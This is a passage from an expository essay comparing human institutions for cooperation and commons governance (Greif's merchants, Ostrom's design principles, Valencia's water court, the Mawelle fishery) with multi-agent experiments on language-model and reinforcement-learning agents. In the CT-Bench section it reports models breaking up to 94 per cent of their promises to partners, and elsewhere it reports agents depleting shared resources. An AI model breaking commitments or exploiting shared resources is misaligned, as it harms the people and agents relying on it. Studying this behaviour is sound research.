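CoopEval also left out the choice of partner that the merchants relied on. A Maghribi who heard that an agent was dishonest could hire somebody else, but players in CoopEval had to play whichever partner they drew. They could punish a cheat only by defecting, which then went on their own record.

Ren, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *Reputation as a Solution to Cooperation Collapse in LLM-based MASs*, gave agents this choice and found that reputation worked very well. Twenty agents running GPT-4o mini met in pairs. After each meeting, an agent wrote a short assessment of its partner, scored it from −1 to 1 and decided whether to stay in contact. It could also gossip about the partner to others. The agents played a prisoner's dilemma, decided whether to join a voluntary scheme to save energy, and made investments that the other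 party could fail to honour. Removing parts of the system gave these rates of cooperation:

| | Prisoner's dilemma | Energy scheme | Investment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full system | 93% | 85% | 98% |
| No gossip | 90% | 81% | 96% |
| Gossip but no reputations | 46% | 29% | 26% |
| Neither | 9% | 19% | 17% |

This clearly passes the removal test, since cooperation collapsed without the system. Bad behaviour also had consequences, because agents cut off partners with low scores. Those partners ended up isolated, while cooperative agents formed close-knit groups.

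But the table doesn't show a coalition of the kind Greif described. When agents had no gossip and judged others solely by their own dealings with them, cooperation fell by only two to four percentage points. This is closer to Greif's account of Genoese merchants, who dismissed agents who had cheated them but did not punish those who had cheated others. About 90 per cent of the gossip in the energy scheme was positive, which would make it a poor way to warn others about cheats. With only twenty agents, each could probably learn a good deal first-hand, and gossip might matter more in a larger group.

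Ren and colleagues also gave their agents some of the motivation to cooperate. They described some agents as caring about the common good and others as self-interested, and prompted agents to think about their reputations after each meeting. Every agent in CoopEval, by contrast, had instructions to maximise its own points. It is hard to tell how much of the gap between the two studies' results comes from these differences in instructions and how much from the freedom to choose partners. An experiment that let CoopEval's agents refuse a partner would help to settle this.

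### Agents that negotiate their own terms

CoopEval's agents drew up contracts for games with only a few possible moves. Wyse, Bustos and colleagues (2026), in *Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts*, set a harder bargaining problem, CT-Bench. Two players cross a board of sixteen squares, mostly red and blue, and give up a chip of the matching colour for each square they enter. One player starts with 14 red chips and the other with 14 blue. Each gets 20 points for reaching the far corner and 5 for every chip left over.

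In the main version, players cannot swap chips. Instead, one can promise to pay for the other's later moves and then break the promise. The merchant who sends his pepper abroad and waits to be paid faces the same problem. The six models tested broke 32 per cent of their promises on average, from 1 per cent for Claude Haiku 4.5 to 94 per cent for Qwen3-30B.

The researchers then gave the players up to eight turns to negotiate a contract before the first move. A separate language model acted as judge. In one version, the players agreed who would pay for which squares, and the judge turned the terms into code that ran automatically. In another, the same kind of terms stayed in ordinary language, and the judge reread the whole negotiation before each move to decide whether the agreement covered that move. In the third, the players agreed to share the points for finishing.

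| Contract | Share of the best possible joint score | Games in which both players finished |
|---|---|---|
| None | 77% | 60% |
| Squares, as code | 89% | 79% |
| Squares, in ordinary language | 75% | 57% |
| Points for finishing | 78% | 62% |

The coded contracts helped most when players had to rely on each other's promises. In a version of the game where players exchanged chips on the spot, and so had no promises to break, the contracts raised the joint score only from 81 to 84 per cent.

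Contracts in ordinary language produced poor results because the players behaved differently under them. The judge made only three mistakes in the 1,155 moves it approved. On boards where each player needed two chips from the other, both kinds of contract covered about 1.3 squares per player, so the players still had to make further deals. They proposed 3.0 such deals per game with a coded contract, but only 1.4 with one in ordinary language. When they declined a deal, they gave the existing contract as a reason 94 per cent of the time if it was in ordinary language, against 74 per cent if it was coded. Players with ordinary-language contracts seem to have treated an incomplete agreement as complete, and both players finished less often than with no contract.

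Bargaining power also affected the terms. On half of the boards, the red player could finish alone but the blue player could not. Contracts over squares mostly helped the weaker blue player. In coded form, they raised blue's average score by 68 per cent and made no significant difference to red's, so the stronger player often helped without getting anything in return. Contracts over points were much harsher. On 39 per cent of these boards, only one player received any points from the other for finishing. Take-it-or-leave-it offers gained the red player 7.4 points on average. In tests with GPT-4.1, the red player gained a net 12.9 points when the two could see each other's position and chips, and 5.1 when they could not.

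Wyse and colleagues paired each model only with a copy of itself and mostly ran each board once. Within those limits, the study shows that language-model agents can write workable terms for an unfamiliar problem. It also shows that the form of a contract, which the researchers chose, affects how well it works and who gains from it.

### Who does the enforcing

Wherever agents made binding agreements in these experiments, the researchers' software enforced them. The agents did not have to pay for enforcement and could not bribe the enforcer. In CT-Bench, a player who had promised a chip under a coded contract but no longer had one to give scored zero immediately, a penalty that no merchant court could have imposed so reliably.

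The agents in CoopEval came closest to creating an enforcer, because they designed mediators and voted on them. But they did not have to find someone willing to be the mediator, pay it, or give it a reason to stick to the plan. Those were the hard parts for people, since even a judge who only keeps a list can extort bribes. An agent can track reputations alone and without being asked, but a court needs someone to run it, and everyone would prefer that others pay for it.

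None of these experiments let agents try to solve that problem, so they are not evidence that agents would fail. The closest test was the version of the reputation experiment in which agents had to judge each other without any reward for judging well, and they did not learn to cooperate without help. A fuller test would make enforcement take resources, allow the enforcer to cheat, and let the agents decide who should enforce the rules and how to supply those resources.

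## Shared resources governed by people and by artificial agents

For centuries, some farming and fishing communities have chosen and paid their own guards and set their own fines. In *Governing the Commons*, Ostrom asked how they manage to look after a common-pool resource this way.

Suppose ten people fish a lake that can hold 300 fish. Fisheries biologists often assume that the fish left after each season's catch multiply like this:

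growth = r × fish left × (1 − fish left/300)

If r is 0.6, growth is greatest when 150 fish are left. The lake then produces 45 new fish a season, or 4.5 per person, for as long as the group takes no more than that.

Suppose the group has fished the lake down to 75. One more fish left in the water becomes 1.3 fish by next season. If the ten people share the next catch equally, the person who left it gets only 0.13 of a fish next season instead of a whole one today. A sole owner would get all 1.3, and would wait if he valued a fish next season at more than about 0.77 of a fish today. This is why many economists recommended either private ownership or government control.

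Ostrom objected that both remedies hand the problem to an outsider and leave the outsider's motives unexplained. A group that governs itself has to get its members to keep their promises even when they would gain by breaking them. A farmer who has agreed to take turns drawing water may lose his whole crop in a dry week unless he steals water. He will keep to the agreement only if he expects his neighbours to catch him if he cheats and thinks they are keeping to it too.

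### Eight principles

Ostrom compared long-lived systems in Switzerland, Japan, Spain and the Philippines and found that their rules differed a great deal. Even neighbouring Spanish irrigation systems shared out water in different ways. The systems had more general features in common, which she listed as design principles:

1. Boundaries: it is clear who may use the resource and how far it extends.
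2. Fit: the rules suit local conditions, and people who take more also contribute more.
3. Collective choice: most people who live under the rules can help to change them.
4. Monitoring: the monitors are users themselves or answer to the users.
5. Graduated sanctions: penalties depend on how serious the offence is and on the circumstances.
6. Conflict resolution: users can settle disputes quickly, cheaply and locally.
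7. Right to organise: outside authorities do not challenge the users' right to make their own rules.
8. Nesting: in larger systems, small groups work within larger ones.

She called the list "still quite speculative" and did not claim that every principle was necessary.

### Water in Valencia and Castellón

The farms around Valencia, in dry eastern Spain, depend on the River Turia. On 29 May 1435, 84 farmers who drew water from two of its canals met in a monastery to approve written rules. The rules covered who had a right to water, how the farmers would share it, who would maintain the canals and what fines offenders would pay. Some of these customs were already about two centuries old.

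When water is low, which is most of the time, it passes from farm to farm in a fixed order. A farmer whose turn has come takes as much as his crops need, provided he wastes none. If he hasn't opened his gate when the water arrives, he waits for the next round. In a severe drought, officials give priority to the crops that need water most.

This order makes cheating easy to spot, because the next farmer in line is already waiting by the canal and loses out if his neighbour takes too long. The farmers also pay guards to patrol. The guards answer to an elected official, the syndic, who must farm land on the canal himself. Anyone can challenge a farmer, a guard or a syndic before a water court that meets every Thursday outside Valencia's cathedral. The syndics act as judges, except the one whose canal is involved. They decide on the spot, without lawyers and in front of many onlookers.

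Castellón had a similar system, and its books of fines survive from 1443 and 1486. Guards and farmers reported offences that led to 441 fines in the first year and 499 in the second, more than one a day. Ostrom estimates that about 1,000 farmers each had 25 chances a year to steal water. The books record about 200 thefts in a year, so farmers stole on less than 1 per cent of those chances. Even if the guards missed three thefts out of four, the rate would be only about 3 per cent.

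The syndic usually fined people a few pennies at most, although he could impose heavy fines and kept two-thirds of the money, with the rest going to the accuser. Ostrom argues that a heavy fine on a normally honest farmer in a desperate week would have caused resentment, while a small one reminded him that people were watching and showed everyone else that thieves get caught. Persistent offenders could face harsher penalties. In the Japanese villages she describes, penalties ranged from a gift of sake to the guard to banishment.

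Communities sometimes excused offences altogether. During the depression of the 1930s, almost everyone in the Japanese village of Yamanaka broke the rules on cutting wood in the shared forest. Inspectors who saw it kept quiet because they thought the need was real and would pass, and the forest survived. If the villagers had followed the "grim" strategy, the first theft would have ended cooperation for good.

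Ostrom also addresses the problem of second-order free riders. She argues that farmers are willing to obey the rules as long as most others do, so each has a private reason to watch his neighbours. This explains well why people watch each other, but less well why they punish, since a farmer could learn that his neighbour steals and say nothing. In Castellón, the accuser received a share of the fine, which helped give farmers a reason to report what they saw.

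### A fishery that could not limit its nets

The fishers of Mawelle, on the south coast of Sri Lanka, over-fished despite having a good rule. They worked from the beach with large, expensive nets, each of which needed eight men and had eight shares. The crews took turns in a fixed order, which gave everyone a decent living when there were about twenty nets.

But the rotation did not limit the number of nets. With twenty nets there were 160 shares, so a man with one share received 1/160 of the year's catch. If his two sons inherited the share jointly, each would receive 1/320. If one of them helped to make a twenty-first net instead, each would have a full share and receive 1/168. A new net almost doubled the brothers' income and reduced every other shareholder's by about 5 per cent.

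A 1933 law was supposed to limit the number of nets to the 32 then in use. A new road and an ice factory then opened up the market for fresh fish, and prices rose fourfold between 1938 and 1941. By 1945 there were 71 nets, even though each additional net now reduced the total return. The fishers repeatedly asked the government to enforce the limit. In 1946 an official agreed to cap the number at 77, and it rose only slowly for nearly twenty years.

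In 1964 an entrepreneur persuaded a member of parliament to press for more nets. A rival faction did the same through the opposing party, and between them they added 24 nets to the existing 84. The other fishers resisted through a family that had shares in both net 84 and net 1. When its turn came, the family launched net 1, which restarted the rotation before the new nets could join. In 1966 the two sides fought at sea, and police stayed for weeks to make sure the new nets got their turns. By 1971 a crew could expect a turn in the good season only about once every three years.

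Ostrom stresses that the fishers understood what was happening. They could devise rules, and most of them wanted a limit. But national officials had taken over the power to enforce one and used it to help their political allies. The village lacked the right to organise, which is the seventh principle.

### Testing the principles on failures

Ostrom says she selected her long-lived cases because they had endured. A feature shared by all of them does not explain why they lasted if the failures had it too. Her book includes several failures, such as Mawelle, but too few for a proper comparison.

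Cox, Arnold and Villamayor Tomás (2010), in *A Review of Design Principles for Community-based Natural Resource Management*, supplied one. They gathered 91 later studies and drew 77 cases from them, which they classed where possible as successes or failures. They split three of the principles in two:

| Principle | Successes among cases that had it | Successes among cases that lacked it |
|---|---|---|
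| 1. Clear membership | 31 of 39 | 2 of 24 |
| 1. Clear limits to the resource | 22 of 31 | 4 of 11 |
| 2. Rules fit local conditions | 20 of 25 | 0 of 5 |
| 2. Benefits match contributions | 11 of 12 | 1 of 10 |
| 3. Collective choice | 20 of 27 | 6 of 22 |
| 4. Monitors present | 32 of 42 | 3 of 21 |
| 4. Monitors answer to users | 27 of 28 | 2 of 10 |
| 5. Graduated sanctions | 13 of 20 | 4 of 16 |
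| 6. Conflict resolution | 26 of 34 | 2 of 8 |
| 7. Right to organise | 28 of 41 | 3 of 10 |
| 8. Nesting | 27 of 40 | 4 of 11 |

Success was more common with each principle than without it, but the objection about survivors has some force. Among cases with information on nesting, 27 of 31 successes had it, but so did 13 of 20 failures. The evidence for monitors who answer to users is much stronger, because 27 of 29 successes had them and only one of nine failures did.

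Simply having monitors made less difference. The review describes two Nepalese forests with paid guards. In one, the forest's users hired and supervised the guards. In the other, local authorities paid the guards, the users did not supervise them, and people were starting to cut too much timber.

These counts have limits. Each row covers only the cases whose authors wrote about that principle, and 60 of the 91 studies had set out to assess Ostrom's list. Communities that never managed to organise probably attract fewer case studies, so those that did may still be over-represented. The condition of a resource can also affect which institutions a community adopts. One study of 95 Indian forests found guards more often where the forest was in poor condition, apparently because villagers hire them when problems arise.

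Some critics think that the principles are too rigid. Herders in the African Sahel negotiate access to overlapping grazing zones as they go, without fixed boundaries. In one district of Zimbabwe, villagers preferred to spend time reaching agreement about water rather than set up and impose sanctions. Cox and colleagues found that much of the criticism was theoretical, but these examples suggest that close-knit groups can manage with fewer formal rules and sanctions than Valencia has.

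### Talk and punishment in the laboratory

Case studies cannot easily separate the effect of punishment from the effect of people simply talking to each other. Ostrom, James Walker and Roy Gardner did this in a 1992 experiment, *Covenants with and without a Sword*. Groups of eight people repeatedly divided tokens between a safe investment and a shared one, whose return fell once the group put in too much. In some versions they could talk, and in some they could pay a fee to fine another player. The table gives each version's earnings as a percentage of the most that the group could have gained from the shared investment:

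| | Before the cost of fees and fines | After it |
|---|---|---|
| Neither talk nor fines | 21% | – |
| Talk once | 55% | – |
| Talk repeatedly | 73% | – |
| Fines alone | 37% | 9% |
| Talk once, with fines imposed by the experimenters | 85% | 67% |
| Talk once, and the group adopts fines | 93% | 90% |
| Talk once, and the group rejects fines | 56% | – |

With fines alone, people used the shared investment more sensibly but spent so much on fining each other that they ended up worse off than without fines. Talking let them agree on how much each person should invest, so they knew what a fine was for. Groups that chose to adopt fines did best and rarely needed to use them.

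That last result fits the third principle, but it is weaker evidence than the other results. The groups chose whether to have fines, and those that voted for them may already have been keener to cooperate. The comparison between talk alone, fines alone and both together doesn't have this problem.

### Agents that learned to guard a patch

In *A multi-agent reinforcement learning model of common-pool resource appropriation*, Pérolat, Leibo and colleagues (2017) gave a similar problem to reward-trained agents. The study is early, and its agents were simple by today's standards. They moved around a grid collecting apples, which grew back faster when more apples were nearby. A patch picked bare never recovered. Each agent could also fire a beam that briefly removed another agent from the game.

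The agents went through three stages as they learned. At first they wandered at random and collected so little that the apples stayed plentiful. Then they became good at finding apples and stripped the patches early in each game, so their scores collapsed. Later their scores recovered, partly because they had learned to use the beam to knock each other out of the game, which left fewer harvesters at any one time.

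On some maps, walls left apple patches with only a narrow entrance, and some agents learned to hold a patch and drive the others off. An agent with a patch to itself is like the sole owner of the lake, because it can later pick the apples it leaves. The apples lasted longer, but the agents shared them less equally.

The agents held their territories by force. An intruder stayed away because it had learned that going near the patch led to a hit. A stable expectation of force is a first step towards a rule, but property also depends on support from others. When a farmer in Valencia keeps others away from his water, his neighbours recognise his turn, guards protect it, and a court will hear his complaint even if the thief is stronger. The agents' territories had no such support. One way to tell force from property would be to disable a single holder's beam without any visible sign. If other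 agents still kept out after discovering this, or drove intruders away on the holder's behalf, the territory would be much closer to property.

The experimenters supplied the beam, the walls and the rule for how apples grew. The agents learned when to fire the beam and that a guarded patch was worth conserving. They had no way to agree on a harvest limit, so the experiment could not have produced most of what Ostrom describes.

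### Language-model agents at the lake

Language-model agents can at least discuss a limit on what they take from a shared resource. *Cooperate or Collapse* (Piatti, Jin and colleagues, 2024) introduced GovSim, a simulation in which five agents shared a fishery, a pasture or a river that their factories polluted. In the fishery, the lake could hold 100 tons of fish, and whatever the agents left each month doubled, up to that maximum. Starting from a full lake, the group could therefore take 50 tons a month indefinitely. After fishing, the agents learned how much everyone had caught and discussed it.

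Most of the 15 models tested ran the resource down, and the best one sustained it for the full twelve months in fewer than 54 per cent of runs. Groups that could not talk over-used the resource more. Groups did better when the researchers prompted the agents to consider what would happen if everyone acted as they did. Gupta and colleagues quote the example "If everyone fishes more than X, the lake will be empty". These results describe the models of 2024. They also do not show how much the agents worked out for themselves, since that hint supplies the central reasoning.

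Gupta and colleagues hid the payoffs from their agents and added two institutions, punishment and votes on norms. Their lake held up to 300 fish and followed the growth rule given above. In each round, ten villagers chose how hard to fish and ate a fixed amount. The run ended if any villager starved, so a group could fail by fishing too little as well as too much.

The researchers tested seven models on two lakes. In the rich lake, r was 0.6, as in the example, so the fish could replace at most 45 per round. In the poor lake, r was 0.2, which lowered that limit to 15. Each villager began with an altruistic or a selfish belief about fishing.

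On the rich lake, groups running DeepSeek-R1 often survived to the limit of 50 rounds, significantly longer than groups running any other model. Groups running Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4o usually ended at around round 30, whatever beliefs they started with. Groups running smaller models often lasted longer with selfish beliefs, because altruistic villagers sometimes fished so little that they starved. On the poor lake, the larger models did better with altruistic beliefs, and the smaller ones collapsed early with either set of beliefs. A group therefore has to be willing to hold back and also find a limit that suits its own lake, which is Ostrom's second principle.

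In a published example from the rich lake, the DeepSeek and GPT-4o villagers both began by proposing the maximum effort of 1. The DeepSeek group had cut its target to 0.6 by round 10, while the GPT-4o group lowered its target in steps and reached 0.6 only at round 30.

At round 40, the DeepSeek villagers made a more ambitious proposal, that everyone contribute part of their earnings to a common pool according to ability. By round 50, they wanted penalties for fishing outside a narrow range and extra support for two struggling villagers. Nobody had suggested a welfare fund to them, although the model's training data no doubt described many. The simulation gave villagers no way to transfer fish, so they could only talk about the fund.

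Information about other villagers had mixed effects. Groups that started with selfish beliefs and could vote but not see how others were doing lasted 38.2 rounds on average, about 11 more than selfish groups overall. The researchers suggest that seeing who was doing well could make selfish groups less stable. This is plausible, since the villager with the most fish may be the one overfishing the lake.

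The punishments were cruder than those in Castellón. Each took the same amount from the offender, whether it had slightly exceeded the limit or taken everything it could. The paper calls punishment costly, and the agents' instructions mention a deduction for the punisher, but the list of settings puts that deduction at zero. If the agents really lost nothing by punishing, they never faced the second-order problem that Ostrom found puzzling.

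### Over-use when agents cannot agree on anything

Two more recent studies removed nearly all of these institutions. In *Draining the Energy Commons* (Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues, 2026), four copies of the same model each ran a household with solar power and a battery. Each household needed 10 kilowatt-hours a night and had a daytime surplus of 7.25, so together they needed 11 more from a shared reserve. The reserve could hold 60 and started at 30, the level at which it renewed itself fastest. A household could also cut its own demand by up to 3 kilowatt-hours or buy expensive power from the grid.

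The instructions told each agent to keep its own household supplied for as long as the run lasted. They also explained that heavy use could damage the reserve for everyone. The agents could not communicate or see what the others had taken. The researchers changed only how fast the reserve renewed itself, and measured how far it fell, on average, below the level of fastest renewal:

| Fastest renewal per round, against a need of 11 | GPT-5.4-mini | Gemini-3.1-flash-lite | Grok-4.3 |
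|---|---|---|---|
| 13.75 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 11.00 | 0% | 0.5% | 0% |
| 10.00 | 13.2% | 24.1% | 35.5% |
| 9.17 | 39.4% | 45.5% | 57.6% |

The agents looked after the reserve until doing so meant going without something, and then they over-used it. In the scarcest condition, they nearly emptied it in 29 of 30 runs, and most of those runs continued for several more rounds. At least 93 per cent of the grid power they had to buy came in the second half of the run.

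The households needed to give up only a little. With renewal at 9.17 kilowatt-hours a round, they were short by 1.83. Each could have covered its share by using about half a kilowatt-hour less, a sixth of what it could do without.

Self-interest does not fully explain the failure. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues calculated what four self-interested households would do if each followed a fixed policy and gave a set weight, the discount factor, to the future. Households with a discount factor of 0.95 preserved the reserve in every condition, while those with 0.90 depleted it about as badly as Grok did. The models therefore behaved as if impatient, despite instructions to think about later rounds. But the researchers point out that the same pattern could have arisen if the agents misunderstood how the reserve renewed itself or failed to coordinate.

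Letting the models reason for longer helped Gemini but not GPT or Grok. Gemini's average shortfall in the scarcest condition fell from 45.5 to 10.2 per cent. All three were fairly small or inexpensive models, so stronger ones might do better.

Ostrom pointed out that most people who share a resource can talk to each other, unlike the prisoners in the prisoner's dilemma. The agents in this experiment could not. The experiment is a useful measure of what happens without an institution, but it gives no evidence about whether the agents would have created one if they had been able to communicate.

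Group size can matter a great deal when there are no institutions. Willis, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents*, had three models write code for strategies in a game where players could harvest a shared resource lightly or heavily. The researchers asked for some strategies that put the group first and others that put the player first. Players saw only how many others had harvested lightly in the previous round, so they could not single out a cheat.

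The researchers then simulated 512 users who tended to copy whoever was earning more. When the users' agents played in groups of four, they achieved 91 per cent of the best possible result, compared with 15 per cent in groups of 64. In a small group, a player who holds back has a noticeable effect on the stock, and some small groups will by chance consist entirely of cooperators, who do well enough for others to copy them. Large groups rarely consist entirely of cooperators. Willis and colleagues conclude that large deployments of such agents will need institutions to support cooperation.

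### Where the principles came from

Sorting Ostrom's first six principles by origin makes it easier to see what the agents contributed:

| Principle | Pérolat and colleagues | GovSim | Gupta and colleagues | Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boundaries | Appeared on some maps, by force | Built in | Built in | Built in |
| Rules that fit | Absent | Appeared in some groups' talk | Appeared in some groups' votes | Absent |
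| Collective choice | Absent | Built in, as discussion | Built in, as a vote | Absent |
| Monitoring | Built in, within an agent's view | Built in | Built in | Absent |
| Graduated sanctions | Absent | Absent | Proposed at most; penalties were fixed | Absent |
| Conflict resolution | Absent | Only through discussion | Absent | Absent |

The agents succeeded most clearly at finding limits that suited the resource, and they did so where the experimenters had already given them a way to talk or vote. No experiment placed groups within a larger system. There was also no outside authority that could overrule the agents, so no experiment could have failed as Mawelle did. An operator who can change the agents' rules, or admit new agents over their objections, would be in much the same position as the officials in Sri Lanka.

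Monitoring is the principle on which people and agents are hardest to compare. In Cox and colleagues' cases, success was most closely associated with monitors who were accountable to the resource's users. When agents could see what others had taken, the software supplied that information free of charge and without error.

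## Who bears the cost of punishment

Even when everyone can see who has cheated, someone still has to punish the cheat. Greif's merchants had a selfish reason not to hire a cheat, because he would have cost more to employ than an honest agent. In many groups, though, whoever punishes a cheat bears the burden alone, while everyone shares the benefit.

### The gain from leaving it to others

A game that Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Corrupted by Reasoning*, gave to language models has convenient numbers for showing the problem. Seven players get 20 tokens each and can put any number of them into a common pool. The pool grows by 60 per cent, and the players divide it equally. A player who puts in a token therefore gets back only 1.6/7, or about 0.23 of a token. If everyone contributes everything, each player ends up with 32. If one player contributes nothing and the other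 six contribute everything, the free rider has

20 + (6 × 20 × 1.6)/7 = 47.4

and the other six have 27.4 each.

Players can then spend tokens on punishment, and each token spent takes three from its target. Suppose five of the six contributors spend 2 tokens each on the free rider and the sixth spends nothing:

| | Before punishment | After punishment |
|---|---|---|
| Free rider | 47.4 | 17.4 |
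| Contributors who punish | 27.4 | 25.4 |
| Contributor who does not punish | 27.4 | 27.4 |

The punishment is severe enough to leave the free rider with less than the 32 it would have earned by contributing. But the sixth contributor, a second-order free rider who contributes without punishing, earns more than the five who punish. If two of those five also stopped punishing, free riding would still earn less than contributing. If a third stopped as well, the free rider would keep 35.4. When players copy whoever earns more, contributors who don't punish replace those who do, until free riding again earns more than contributing.

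The problem is smaller when players meet repeatedly. If the free rider learns to contribute, each of the others gains 4.6 tokens a round, so one player could spend the 6 tokens needed to make free riding unprofitable and recover them within two rounds. In a group of seventy, where each player's share of the pool is much smaller, the punisher would have to spend 7 tokens and would need 16 rounds to recover them. Even in the small group, every player would prefer that somebody else paid. Henrich and Boyd (2001) point out that when punishing brings the punisher a net gain, punishers can spread at first but will remain a modest share of the population, because other cooperators benefit from the punishment without punishing anyone themselves.

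### Three ways to get punishment paid for

The simplest remedy is to punish people who fail to punish. If the others spent a token on punishing the sixth contributor, it would lose 3, more than the 2 it saved. But someone must spend tokens on that punishment too, and others must punish those who don't, and so on without end. A group can cover every level with one rule that treats any failure of duty, including a failure to punish, as the same offence. Boyd and Richerson (1992), in *Punishment allows the evolution of cooperation (or anything else) in sizable groups*, analysed "moralistic" strategies of this kind and found that they can persist once they are common.

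When everybody in a group contributes, nobody has to punish, so players who are unwilling to punish look the same as those who are willing. The unwilling players can multiply unnoticed until someone fails to contribute.

In *Social learning promotes institutions for governing the commons*, Sigmund, De Silva and colleagues (2010) studied pool punishment, in which players pay into a fund before the game starts to cover the punishment of cheats. This makes non-payers visible even before anyone cheats. In the simulations, players tended to copy those who earned more. When the fund was used to punish non-payers as well as cheats, populations moved from punishing one another individually to paying into the fund. When it was used to punish only cheats, individual punishment did better.

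The drawback is that players pay for the fund even when they all cooperate. If each of the seven players put in 1 token a round, the fund would take a twelfth of what they gain by cooperating, whereas individual players' threats to punish cost nothing as long as they deter. The group also has to keep the enforcer honest, as Valencia's farmers did through their water court.

Neither remedy explains how punishment begins. When punishers are rare, each bears most of the cost alone and soon loses out to everyone else. Boyd, Gintis and Bowles, in *Coordinated Punishment of Defectors Sustains Cooperation and Can Proliferate When Rare*, observe that people often punish free riders together, when it is cost-effective. In the seven-player game, a lone punisher has to spend 6 tokens, but six acting together spend only 1 each. A player who waits until enough others are willing never has to spend all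 6. Players then need a way to find out who is willing, which many experiments with artificial agents don't provide.

### People who moved to the group with sanctions

Competition between groups can also favour enforcement. Gürerk, Irlenbusch and Rockenbach (2006), in *The competitive advantage of sanctioning institutions*, had people play a public goods game in which they could repeatedly choose between two groups. Only members of one group could reward and punish each other after contributing.

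Participants at first tended to prefer the group without sanctions, but by the final rounds 92.9 per cent chose the group with sanctions and 86.1 per cent contributed at least 15 of their 20 tokens. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues report that participants contributed 18.3 tokens on average and used 1.66 punishments for every reward.

Second-order free riding is less serious when almost everyone contributes. There is then hardly anyone to punish, so those who punish earn nearly as much as those who don't. A slight dislike of cheats, or a habit of doing what others do, may be enough to keep people punishing.

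But the experimenters had already built the group with sanctions and given its members the power to punish, so participants only had to choose which group to join. They could also leave a bad group for free. The fishers of Mawelle, whose crews held shares in expensive nets, could not have moved to a better-run beach so easily.

### Punishment can uphold almost anything

Boyd and Richerson's "Punishment Allows the Evolution of Cooperation (or Anything Else) in Sizable Groups" shows that moralistic punishment can stabilise cooperation. Its most important finding for artificial agents is that such punishment can also stabilise almost any other behaviour, including behaviour that does the group no good.

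Suppose the seven players have a custom of destroying 15 of their 20 tokens every round. Each of them spends 1 token on anyone who refuses, and treats anyone who fails to punish as another offender. A player who refuses saves 15 tokens and loses 18 to the other six, so it is better off complying. A player who declines to punish saves 1 token and risks a similar loss. Nobody gains by departing from the custom alone, although everyone would have four times as much without it. The custom lasts as long as

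cost of complying < loss imposed by the others,

and the benefit to the group appears nowhere in that condition. The same players could just as well punish anyone who contributed to the pool. Gintis (2001), in *The Puzzle of Prosociality*, similarly shows that norms which lower both individual and group payoffs can be stable.

This is a reason to doubt that agents that learn to enforce rules will learn to cooperate as a result. Like the folk theorem, the result describes what can last but not what will arise. Even a norm that helps a group's members may harm outsiders, as when sellers or their pricing programs punish a rival for cutting its prices.

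Competition between groups offers some protection against harmful norms. If the token-burners could see a neighboring group of contributors and were free to join it, they would presumably leave. Harmful norms are therefore most likely to survive where there is only one group or where members cannot leave.

### Reward-trained agents that learned to punish

Between 2020 and 2023, several studies tested whether agents trained by reward could learn to punish. The agents were small neural networks that are now dated, but the studies are still useful because each shows what the researchers had to supply.

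*Spurious normativity enhances learning of compliance and enforcement behavior in artificial agents* (Köster, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2022) gives fuller results from the experiment with poisonous berries. Eight agents at a time collected berries worth 4 points each. One colour was poisonous, and a hundred steps after an agent ate a berry of that colour, each further berry earned it only 1 point. Without a taboo, agents never learned to avoid the poison, because they had eaten many other berries before the harm appeared. Under the taboo, an agent that ate a poisonous berry looked a different colour to the others, who could hit it with a beam that took 35 points from it.

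The agents first stopped hitting agents that had done nothing wrong, then became better at hitting offenders, and finally began to avoid the forbidden berry. An extra taboo on a harmless berry helped by giving them more offenders to practise punishing. In the middle of training, groups with the extra taboo earned more in total than groups with only the useful one, but this advantage had disappeared by the later stages.

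An agent gained a net 15 points by punishing an offender, because it lost 20 points for firing the beam but collected the 35 the offender lost. Punishing offenders therefore required no sacrifice, so second-order free riding could not arise. Köster and colleagues compare this to medieval Iceland, where anyone could take an outlaw's property without fear of reprisal. There was also no social dilemma, because berries were plentiful and the poison hurt only the agent that ate it.

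In *A learning agent that acquires social norms from public sanctions* (Vinitsky, Köster and colleagues, 2021), the agents settle what to punish. In one of the paper's two games, agents could replant berry patches in red, green or blue. The more patches a colour covered, the faster its berries grew, so the agents did best if they agreed on one colour. But planting took time that an agent could have spent eating, and half the agents got double points for red berries and the other half for green.

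Every agent could see a public record of who had hit whom with a punishing beam, and what the target had looked like just before. Each agent learned from this record to predict whether the group would punish another agent's behaviour. The researchers gave each agent a bonus for punishing behaviour that it predicted the group would punish, and a penalty for punishing behaviour that it predicted the group would not.

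The researchers gave the agents these incentives to enforce norms, but the norms grew out of chance patterns in the agents' early behaviour. One colour came to cover more than half of the patches on average, and the groups earned more than groups of ordinary agents. Ordinary agents used the beam about as often, since it also kept rivals away from berries, so the improvement must have come from what the incentivised agents punished.

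In some runs, the group settled on blue, which no agent preferred to red or green. These agents enforced a rule that suited none of them particularly well, as expected from Boyd and Richerson's result.

Only *Investigating the Impact of Direct Punishment on the Emergence of Cooperation* (Dasgupta and Musolesi, 2023) varied the motive for punishing. Five agents played repeated prisoner's dilemmas. After each round, agents could punish their partner (direct punishment), an agent from a game they had not played in (third-party punishment), or both, depending on the version. Agents gained a better reputation by cooperating or by punishing defectors, and in some versions they could use reputations to choose their partners.

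Under the first set of rewards, an agent that punished a defector lost 3 points overall. No population learned to punish or to cooperate, even when punishers gained in reputation and agents could choose their partners. When the rewards were changed so that a punisher gained 2 points overall, every population came to cooperate.

This is good evidence that a motive the experimenter supplies can decide the outcome, but the version without that motive was a hard test. A punisher gave up 3 points to take 3 from a defector, whereas each token spent in the seven-player game takes away three. An agent with a better reputation also had to wait up to ten rounds before others next chose partners, which may have made the benefit hard to learn. Agents might have managed without the supplied motive if punishers had given up fewer points or benefited sooner.

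Once agents gained from punishing, third-party punishment led to more cooperation than direct punishment, and the two together led to the most cooperation in the shortest time. But populations with only direct punishment, or with direct punishment and partner choice, earned the most. Their agents kept meeting defectors for longer, so they learned to punish only defectors. Under third-party punishment, cooperation spread so quickly that agents met few defectors, and some kept wasting points on punishing cooperators. As in the berry experiment, agents had to meet offenders to learn enforcement.

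Rewarding punishers can be realistic, since Castellón gave accusers a share of the fine, but someone has to provide the reward. In the berry experiment, the offender's loss covered the punisher's reward. In Dasgupta and Musolesi's experiment, the punisher received 12 points for punishing a defector who lost only 3, so a real group would have had to supply the other 9.

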